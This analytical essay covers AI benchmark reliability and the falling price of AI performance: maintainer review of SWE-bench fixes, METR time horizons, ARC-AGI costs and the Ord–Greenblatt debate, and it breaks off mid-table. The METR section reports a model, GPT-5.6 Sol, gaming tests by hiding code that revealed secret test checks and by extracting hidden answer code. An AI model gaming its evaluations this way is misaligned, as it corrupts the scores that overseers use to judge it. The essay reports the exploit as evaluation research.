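Software developers already depend on automated checks, so scores might carry over well to their work. In March, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined this using SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of real problems in open-source software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

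Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the tests. The reviewers decided whether they would accept each fix into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower under maintainers' review than on the tests.

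Some of the rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected most of the additional passing fixes for poor quality.

Weak grading is clearly the main cause here. Heavy inference compute had little to do with it, since each model submitted one solution and got no feedback from reviewers, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. The fixes were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR comparison used changes averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

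The gap seemed to be growing by almost ten points a year, but the growth is no longer statistically significant when METR counts only models that were the best available on release. The newest model in the study is from 2025.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out in an audit of coding benchmarks that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR's reviewers saw 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a fix for only one of those problems. The sample is small, but it suggests that overly strict tests rejected few good fixes in these projects.

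When a system keeps trying until the tests pass, test errors that let bad code through matter more, because extra attempts don't make the tests check whether the code is readable and leaves the rest of the project intact.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June, METR (2026) encountered a more extreme grading problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

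Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed what the secret tests were checking. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how these attempts are scored.

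| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most.

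Counting cheating as success is plainly wrong for an employer, who can't use a program that works only by reading the answer sheet. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because Sol might have managed some of those tasks honestly. But it could also be too generous if some cheating went unnoticed. METR does not treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions.)

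Sol's exploits are the same kind of false pass that Stroebl and colleagues found in small coding exercises, except that Sol actively looked for them. A larger compute budget might give a model more time to find such exploits, but METR's figures don't show whether it does. They do show that a score can be off by a factor of 24 because of the grading alone.

### Paid projects and open research questions

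Tests of complete jobs avoid some of these problems, because people judge the finished work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects from many sectors. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, although leading models already scored well on many academic benchmarks.

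That figure is from October 2025 and provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show how far performance on paid work could lag behind benchmark scores at the time. The most natural explanation is that the benchmarks covered different work, since a freelance job involves files, tools and a client's unstated expectations, and most benchmarks test few of these. Lenient marking of the projects can't explain the low result, because it would have raised it, and heavy inference compute is not an obvious explanation either.

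The same difficulty is more acute in research, because nobody has the answer yet. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, addresses this with a method called shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet published. They gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days to work and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The researchers who had written the papers then graded what it produced. Since the papers were unpublished, the agent could not have seen the answers in training.

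The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. They wrote the code and ran the experiments, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

The two case studies come closest of all this evidence to what the LessWrong commenter predicted about o3. The agents had plenty of computation and succeeded at engineering, where code either runs or fails, but they failed at deciding what the experiments meant and which ones were worth running, where they had nothing to check their answers against. Neither lenient marking nor leaked answers can explain this pattern.

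But there are only two cases, and other explanations remain possible. The original authors had spent a long time with their own answers and might undervalue a different approach, although that alone would not usually produce a verdict as harsh as "no substantial progress". No human researcher got the same six days, so we don't know how well a capable newcomer would have done. The models may also have had far less training on judging research questions than on writing code, because developers can generate automatically marked coding exercises much more easily. In that case, the lack of an automatic check on research judgment limited what the models learned in training, and a model could fail in the same way even when using very little computation.

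### When a score predicts other work

ARC Prize has proposed that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when the underlying model knows enough about the field and the task gives a dependable signal of whether an answer is right. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues stress the need for knowledge, and argue that these models' reasoning is still tied to what the models already know in a way that human reasoning is not.

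The rule fits the research case studies well, and it fits the software results as long as the signal is what the maintainers want and not just what the tests measure. Go is harder to fit. The rules of the game gave KataGo a signal of who had won, and it had an enormous amount of experience, but a trick that a person could learn still beat it. That experience left out a kind of position that ordinary opponents almost never create.

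A score is a good guide to performance on other work when that work resembles what the system was trained on, the scoring criteria match what users want, and nobody is deliberately looking for cases where the system fails. Users can often check these conditions without knowing how much computation the system used. A company that wants small fixes to a well-tested program can learn a good deal from SWE-bench Verified, especially if its own developers review a sample of the output, but it can learn very little from the benchmark about which product to build next.

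If a system got its score by making many attempts and letting a test suite choose among them, a user without such a test suite should expect roughly the single-attempt score. This is a strong reason to ask how many attempts lie behind a result and how the winner was selected. The same concern does not apply to a model merely because it thinks for a long time before giving one answer.

A direct test of whether long thinking harms transfer would vary only one model's thinking budget and check whether the model can also solve altered versions of the extra tasks it solves with a larger budget. The comparison of o3 at low and medium effort on ConceptARC comes closest to this, but its two halves give conflicting results.

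## How fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls

The price of matching the o3 preview on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle fell below a person's fee in little more than a year. At the fourfold annual fall Ord estimated, this would have taken until late 2029. Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

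### What the price measures

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any system on sale can reach a given standard at a given date. *Token Arena* (2026) gives a formula for what a single system costs per correct answer:

Price per correct answer = price per token × tokens per answer / share of answers that are correct

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per answer and is right 80% of the time. Each correct answer then costs 25 cents on average. Its successor costs $14 per million tokens, but uses 5,000 tokens per answer and is right 90% of the time, so a correct answer costs about 8 cents. The price of a correct answer has fallen by about two thirds, even though the price per token has risen by 40%.

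OpenAI raised its token prices by 40 percent in December 2025. GPT-5.2 was priced at $1.75 per million tokens read and $14 per million written, up from $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Judged by token prices alone, AI would have seemed to be getting more expensive.

Dividing cost by accuracy assumes that a wrong answer costs only the price of its tokens. That is fair if a test suite rejects the answer, but it understates the cost if somebody acts on it. The division can also produce startling trends. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) fits a halving time of 23.2 days to the record-low model cost per completed step of a robot's task, which would be a fall by a factor of more than 50,000 over a full year. A model that completes almost nothing has an enormous cost per completed step, so the arrival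 of the first competent models causes a steep drop that cannot be repeated.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but showed almost no trend for flagship models. The best system can also cost far more than the cheapest adequate one. On the long command-line jobs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), the cost per solved task ranged from $19 for Hunyuan hy4 to $838 for GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks.

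### What makes it fall

Cheaper chips account for a modest part of the fall. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the price of data-centre chips for a given amount of 16-bit arithmetic falls by about 30% a year (a factor of 1.4), or about 41% (a factor of 1.7) if models can use less precise numbers, which take less work to multiply. At 30% a year, cheaper chips alone would take 19 years to bring o3's $4,560 per puzzle down to the $5 that ARC Prize paid people.

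Developers have also found ways to get the same answers from smaller models. In distillation, a large model generates good solutions and the developer trains a smaller model to imitate them. A model with a tenth as many active parameters costs roughly a tenth as much to run.

More efficient serving lowers the cost of running a model without changing its size. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Other methods compress the intermediate results a model keeps in memory as it generates text.

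Models can also learn to reach the same answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025 o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million at its low reasoning setting. The cost fell about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. It fell much less than the number of tokens because each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much.

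Prices also fall when sellers accept thinner margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from technical progress. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price per token at the time, and kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. They used these models to estimate how fast the cost of a constant score fell.

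To isolate the effect of profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the estimate with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to serve these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. The researchers attributed any faster fall in the full sample to thinner margins. After also allowing for cheaper chips, they attributed the rest of the fall to better algorithms.

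| Annual factor | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall for open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Implied by thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Remainder, counted as algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The last three rows multiply to give the first. "Algorithms" covers distillation, serving and shorter reasoning, because their effects can't be separated in the data. The margins row is the least certain, because the 90% intervals for the two AIME estimates overlap (5 to 26 for all models and 2 to 11 for open ones). Private models may also have become more efficient faster than open ones, and this method would wrongly count that difference as a cut in profit margins.

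The split matters for forecasting because competition can only push a price down to cost, as Gundlach and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of the analysis. Once a seller has given up its margin, it has no more margin to cut, but better algorithms could keep lowering the cost.

### Why the estimates differ

The highest estimates are for the price per token. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that reached each of several scores on six benchmarks, and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of about 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year.

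In *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls, based on the full cost of a task. Their estimate was about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. They used five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and assumed that buyers always switch to the cheapest model that is good enough.

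The lowest estimate comes from Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index like those statistical agencies use for computers. The index covers models of all ability levels and estimates how the list price per token changes when ability stays constant. It fell by about 40% a year over the 18 months to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

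| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | cheapest token at a given score | about three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median about 50 |
| Emberson and Roodman | cheapest cost per task at a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cost of a benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath example | cost of scoring about 27% | April to December 2025 | about 5 |
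| Zhu | list price per token across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Part of the gap between the first row and the next three comes from measuring price per token. Reasoning models can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use, because they write so many tokens. Many per-token estimates also average the prices of reading and writing, assuming three tokens read for each one written. That ratio suits a model that summarises documents much better than one that reasons at length about a short puzzle. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reading had fallen almost twice as fast as the price of writing. Epoch AI now says that its 2025 figure is not ideal evidence, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably unusually vulnerable to training on the benchmarks.

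The measured rate of decline depends even more on how recently a system first reached the score. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Emberson and Roodman's report, says the price fell by an average of 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given score, but by only 32% two years later. These are annual factors of about 75 and a little under 5, so the same method can produce a rate near either end of the range, depending on whether it uses newer or older scores. The slowdown appeared in three of the five benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

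One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until its competitors catch up. This would also explain why some individual examples show such large drops. Pplware reports a 725-fold drop in the cost of scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond, from $0.30 per question with o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the report's own average. Pplware dates the first model to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, so it probably means o3-mini.

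Zhu's figure is low partly because he tracks the whole market, not just the cheapest models. But when he tracked only the lowest price among models above a fixed level of ability, it still fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Several models had already passed both levels by January 2025, so the steepest part of the fall was probably over. Price per token also leaves out any savings from shorter answers.

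His index does show how the fall happens. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and an index that follows individual models fell by only 7% a year. Nearly all of the decline in his index came from new models that offered more ability at a similar price. Half of it came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. Because the annual rate depends on a few launches, moving the measuring period by a month or two can change it a lot.

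Zhu concludes that his data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task. This is weak evidence against the faster estimates, because he had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and applied them to all earlier months. His data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Emberson and Roodman's data.

For software engineering, a fall in price is plausible but poorly measured. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate for SWE-bench Verified is a 4.7-fold fall per year, based on 13 data points. The interval runs from 0.7, which would mean the price had risen, to 32.

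### ARC-AGI-1 from $4,560 to 52 cents

The o3 preview's larger setting cost $4,560 per puzzle, 912 times a person's $5 fee. If the price falls by a factor of f each year, it reaches $5 after log(912) / log(f) years.

| Annual factor | Years to reach $5 | Starting from December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | early 2029 |
| 10 | 3.0 | end of 2027 |
| 13 | 2.7 | August 2027 |
| 50 | 1.7 | September 2026 |

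The price of a score that a system has only just reached probably doesn't fall at a constant rate. If the quarterly fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years and then stays at 32%, the price reaches $5 after about 2.6 years, close to the time it would take with a constant 13-fold fall a year.

The price actually fell faster than any of these. In December 2025, ARC Prize verified that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, according to an announcement quoted by Willison. That was about 390 times cheaper than o3 a year earlier, and the score was slightly higher. In early 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle, about a tenth of the human fee.

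Very little of the first drop came from cheaper tokens. ARC Prize's estimate for o3 assumes $80 per million tokens, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro cost $168 per million output tokens. At that price, $11.64 buys at most about 69,000 tokens, compared with the 57 million that o3 used per puzzle. A single o3 sample was about 56,000 tokens long, so the $11.64 covers little more text than one of o3's 1,024 attempts.

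Computation probably fell by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, which fell 800-fold. GPT-5.2 Pro's tokens cost 12 times as much as ordinary GPT-5.2's, presumably because OpenAI does more computation for each token it bills. If extra computation accounts for the whole price difference, GPT-5.2 Pro used the equivalent of about 830,000 ordinary GPT-5.2 tokens, which is still only about a seventieth of o3's total.

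A serious weakness of this comparison is that its starting price is only an estimate. With the earlier estimates of about $3,000 and $30,000, the first year's fall would be 260-fold or almost 2,600-fold. The 1,024-sample setting also cost far more than the six-sample setting for a gain of only 12 points. The six-sample setting scored 75.7% for $26, which is a much more sensible starting price. Measured from there, the price had fallen 50-fold by the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro's result, though this slightly understates the fall because Gemini's score was far higher.

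Training on similar puzzles also distorts the comparison, and it is harder to correct for. The price per puzzle excludes what developers spent on preparation. A company that trains a model on a million invented puzzles pays for them once, and the model can then solve new ones cheaply. Some of the apparent saving may therefore be spending that moved from inference to training. The December version of o3 had also trained on ARC puzzles, but later developers had more time and material. The 2025 ARC competition alone attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues, and few jobs get that much attention from engineers.

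Even a small benefit from practice could have a large effect on price. The o3 preview's last 12 points took about 170 times as many samples, so if familiarity with the format adds a dozen points to a newer model's score, that model could reach the same score with a hundredth of the computation. The ARC-AGI-1 series is good evidence that solving these puzzles became very cheap, but a poor basis for predicting how quickly the price of an unfamiliar kind of reasoning will fall.

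Cheap results can also depend on software built for the test. When Poetiq reported 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with GPT-5.2, it stressed that the model had received no special training. According to The Decoder, an observer objected that Poetiq's method was specific to ARC and might not transfer to real work.

### Brittle models, list prices and scarce chips

The cheapest models at a given level of benchmark performance may be less capable than their scores suggest. Epoch AI thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle than the large models they are trained to match, and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If so, the real fall in price is smaller than the measured one, because a buyer with unusual or messy work would still need the larger model. Epoch AI also expects distillation to lower prices only so far, since a model with too few parameters probably can't have strong general abilities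 however well its developer trains it.

When Zhu audited his own index, he found that on six of the nine benchmarks he could test, models from different years scored differently even when their estimated ability was the same, as they would if newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it lowered the price the index attached to each gain in ability. The same improvement in models then counted for less, so with the simplest of his three statistical methods, the estimated fall in price slowed from 59% to 32% a year. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still give a very inaccurate rate of price decline.

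Buyers who don't keep switching models also save less than the lowest price suggests. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analogue circuits, found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen sharply. But on questions that both older and recent models had answered correctly, the median price of a correct answer fell only from $0.052 to $0.039. When compared question by question, the price rose, because answer length grew faster than the price per token fell.

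All of these estimates rely on list prices, which differ from what customers pay and from what the service costs to provide. Large customers negotiate private discounts, and many companies charge less for repeated text or for work that can wait. Prices can also vary by time of day. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) used DeepSeek's official peak rates from September 2026, $1.32 per million tokens read and $3.96 per million written, and left out the cheaper off-peak rates. If discounts have grown, real prices have fallen faster than list prices. If companies sell below cost to win customers, the cost has fallen more slowly than the price, and the price could go back up.

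Prices did not rise generally in the second half of 2026. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. But chips remained scarce, and in November Epoch AI wrote that demand for them "continues to outstrip supply". A shortage lets sellers keep prices above cost even while the technology improves.

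Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing capacity of its chips had grown 2.6-fold. Running a model depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, which the price per unit of arithmetic does not reflect. The usual figure of 30% a year may therefore understate what newer hardware contributes. Whether customers benefit depends on how fast their demand for agents grows.

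## Whether the newest abilities cost more relative to human labour

These estimates of falling prices all measure the cost of a level of performance that some system had already reached. New abilities could be getting more expensive at the same time. A customer might pay a few cents for a task that cost thousands of dollars two years earlier, yet pay more than ever for the hardest task the newest model can do. If the cost of the hardest tasks rises faster than what a person would charge for them, AI's record performances will depend increasingly on heavy spending.

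METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, but not the cost of completing them. Toby Ord and Ryan Greenblatt disagree about how that cost has been changing.

### Ord's hourly costs

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord defines a model's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. A model that costs $30 to run on a task that takes a person two hours therefore has an hourly cost of $15.

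Ord could not get this figure from METR's bills. METR lets each model run until more spending stops helping, and sometimes long after that, so the bills overstate the cost of reaching the horizon by an unknown amount. He instead used a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows how each model's time horizon grows as spending per task rises and includes a line for human engineers. Both axes are logarithmic. The human line is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

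He then worked in four steps:

1. He drew lines of constant hourly cost. On this chart they are straight lines with a slope of 1, because doubling both the cost and the length of a task leaves the hourly cost unchanged.
2. For each model, he found the cheapest of these lines that the model's curve touches. He calls the point where they touch the "sweet spot", and it is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. Below that budget, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%. Above it, the horizon grows by less than 1%.
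3. He marked a "saturation point" where the slope has dropped to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so that 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He admits that one tenth is an arbitrary choice.
4. He plotted the sweet spots, and then the saturation points, to see whether models with longer horizons also cost more per hour.

(Ord says that diminishing marginal returns set in exactly at the sweet spot, but they set in somewhat earlier. At the sweet spot, one more dollar adds exactly as much task length as the average dollar so far.)

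| | Hourly cost at the sweet spot | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4, from xAI | $0.40 | $13 where its plateau starts |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

The rates for GPT-5 imply that it costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs $525 to run on a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it fails half the time.

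In both plots, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending accounted for part of METR's trend. In February 2026, he called it "weak evidence of a noisy trend" in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum.

The later description is fairer, given the problems Ord lists. METR seems to have estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects the true costs were several times lower. If the estimates were five times too high, o3 would cost $70 an hour at its full horizon, well below the engineer's rate. The chart also covers only a few models. Ord plotted cost against time horizon instead of release date and calculated no trend lines. Some curves jump at the end because the models did not submit their answers until the last moment.

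A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, gives him some support. Longer horizons still went with higher token use, though the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller.

Epoch AI points out that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis doesn't show how cheap the same performance later became. This limits its use as evidence about lasting costs, but doesn't weaken Ord's claim about what new abilities cost when they first appear.

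### Greenblatt's cost ratio

In February 2026, Greenblatt, who had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each ARC puzzle, replied to the general worry about costs in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Greenblatt argues that models could be using more computation because they are doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or because they cost more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

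Two hypothetical series of models illustrate the difference. Both start with a model that does one-hour tasks for $12, and each new release does tasks eight times as long.

| Longest task | Engineer's fee at $120 an hour | Series A: cost | Series A: cost ratio | Series B: cost | Series B: cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | $12 | 10% | $12 | 10% |
| 8 hours | $960 | $96 | 10% | $768 | 80% |
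| 64 hours | $7,680 | $768 | 10% | $49,152 | 640% |

The cost per task rises exponentially in both series. Series A stays at a tenth of the cost of human labour and could remain there for as long as its abilities improve. Series B costs more than human labour by its third release, so nobody would have a commercial reason to use it on 64-hour tasks until prices fell.

Greenblatt's distinction is a good answer to arguments based only on total spending or token counts. It doesn't undermine Ord's hourly cost, which already divides by the length of the task. Dividing that hourly cost by an engineer's $120 an hour gives the cost ratio Greenblatt wants to track. Ord had also said that costs tripling each year would be no worry if task lengths tripled too. So the two largely agree on what to measure and mainly disagree about whether the ratio has been rising.

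Greenblatt illustrates what he expects with charts that he says use made-up data. In them, a model's costs at first rise in proportion to task length, as a person's do. Beyond some length they rise faster, and a better model stays in the proportional range for longer. He suspects that most progress in 2025 came from extending this range, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on spending much more relative to the cost of human labour. Where answers are easy to check, he thinks a model past its proportional range might need eight times the computation for tasks twice as long, which would quadruple its cost relative to a person's.

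In the comments, Ord replied that at small budgets METR's curves look even better than Greenblatt supposed. On some of them the horizon seems to grow as the fifth power of spending, so the cost ratio falls steeply until the sweet spot. But the curves of most of OpenAI's models crossed, so whether a newer model was cheaper than an older one depended on the length of the task. Ord thought there probably was a harmless and a harmful kind of inference scaling, but he wasn't sure that Greenblatt had distinguished them correctly.

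Ord also said that even when a new model is better at every budget, its sweet spot and saturation point can both have a higher hourly cost. This can be true of the saturation point, but it cannot be true of the sweet spot. A model that does longer tasks than its predecessor at every budget must have a lower hourly cost at the predecessor's sweet spot, so its own lowest hourly cost must be lower too. To see how the hourly cost can rise at the saturation point, suppose an old model reaches its limit on one-hour tasks, at $10 each. A new model does those tasks for $5 and reaches its limit on four-hour tasks, at $200 each, or $50 an hour. The hourly cost at the saturation point has risen fivefold, even though the new model does everything the old one could for half the price.

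This example may be close to what happened, and it would make both men partly right. Someone with one-hour tasks has gained from the new model. But anyone who uses METR's headline horizon to judge which work is affordable will be misled, because it measures the limit of what the model can do.

Greenblatt's strongest objection to the data was that METR had run the models with large budgets and looked at how they would have done if stopped early, rather than running them separately at each budget. An agent that expects plenty of time may leave an essential part of the job until the end, as GPT-5 did, so stopping it early makes it look much worse than if it had been told to keep costs low. Ord agreed that the curves don't show the best performance available at each cost. The hourly costs he read from them are therefore probably too high, and the error may well differ from model to model.

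### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Another reason Ord expects costs to rise is that developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. This training may teach a model to give better answers at the same length or to make good use of much longer reasoning. Longer reasoning raises the cost of each use, whereas the developer pays for training only once.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord estimated how much training and longer reasoning each contributed to Claude Sonnet 3.7's improvement. He compared the model with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had started from. Using Sonnet 3.7's scores at several reasoning lengths, he worked out what it would score if it wrote no more than the older model. He credited the improvement at equal length to training and the rest to longer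 reasoning.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The split somewhat understates the contribution of training. Sonnet 3.7 gained roughly 28 points on MATH level 5 while writing about 30 times as much as the older model, which probably would not have gained that much from longer output alone. But the split is reasonable for a study of costs, because customers pay for every token regardless of what made it useful.

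These gains count as a rising cost ratio in Greenblatt's sense. The questions stayed the same, so the cost of having people answer them did too, while the model used up to 30 times as many tokens. How much this matters depends on the starting ratio. If a model initially costs 0.1% of a person's fee, two 30-fold increases would bring it to 90% of the fee, and a third would bring it to 27 times the fee.

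Ord argued that developers will find it hard to avoid such increases. According to his paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Developers could make such increases in training at first because they started from a very low base. Ord expects them to become impractical soon, which would leave longer reasoning as the main source of further gains from this approach.

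The main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show its scores on a mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 30 points for inference and 16 for reinforcement learning. At the reinforcement learning rate, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times as much compute, which Ord rounds up to 10,000, or four tenfold increases. He found a broadly similar pattern in o3's training curve and in the steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5.

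Epoch AI doubts that these data can support such a precise figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and each slope depends on only a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in computation as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient in 2024, when it was a small part of the total cost, and developers have probably improved it since.

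The factor of 10,000 is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models on mathematics. Ord's more general claim, that reinforcement learning has helped largely by making longer outputs useful, is better supported. Epoch AI accepts it but adds that harder tasks often need more steps whether a person or a model does them, a case Greenblatt considers harmless.

### Tokens and the length of the task

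Suppose the number of tokens needed for a task grows as the time a human would take, raised to some power b. If the price per token stays constant, the ratio of AI cost to human labour cost grows as human time to the power b − 1. This ratio is constant when b is 1 and rises with task length when b is greater than 1. Several groups published estimates of this relationship in the summer of 2026.

In July AISI combined 211 of METR's software tasks with 78 hacking challenges of its own. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to succeed with the time a skilled person would need. It found that tokens rose with human time as a power law, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so the cost relative to human labour either falls by up to half or stays the same.

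AISI's examples don't fit this reading. In them, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold increase in tokens implies that b is about 1.7. Perhaps AISI meant instead that human time grows as tokens to the power 0.7 to 1.0. Then b would be between 1 and 1.4, which is closer to the examples, and a task ten times as long would need 10 to 27 times as many tokens. AISI had not yet published the technical details, so it isn't clear which it meant.

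*Think Fast* (2026) studies what models can do without writing out their reasoning. It rates each model by the difficulty of the questions it can answer, measured both in human time and in the reasoning tokens that the small model o3-mini needed. Questions that take people ten times as long need about 15 times as many tokens. The reported slope of 0.85 is easy to misread in the same way, because it describes how human time grows with tokens.

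Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs, gives the opposite result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens a model spends per correct answer with the times of the five fastest people on each problem. A model that found answers by inefficient search should fall further behind people as problems get harder, which would make b greater than 1. Most estimates of b were below 1, and for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so was the whole 90% interval.

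| Estimate | Tokens for a task ten times as long | Effect on the cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
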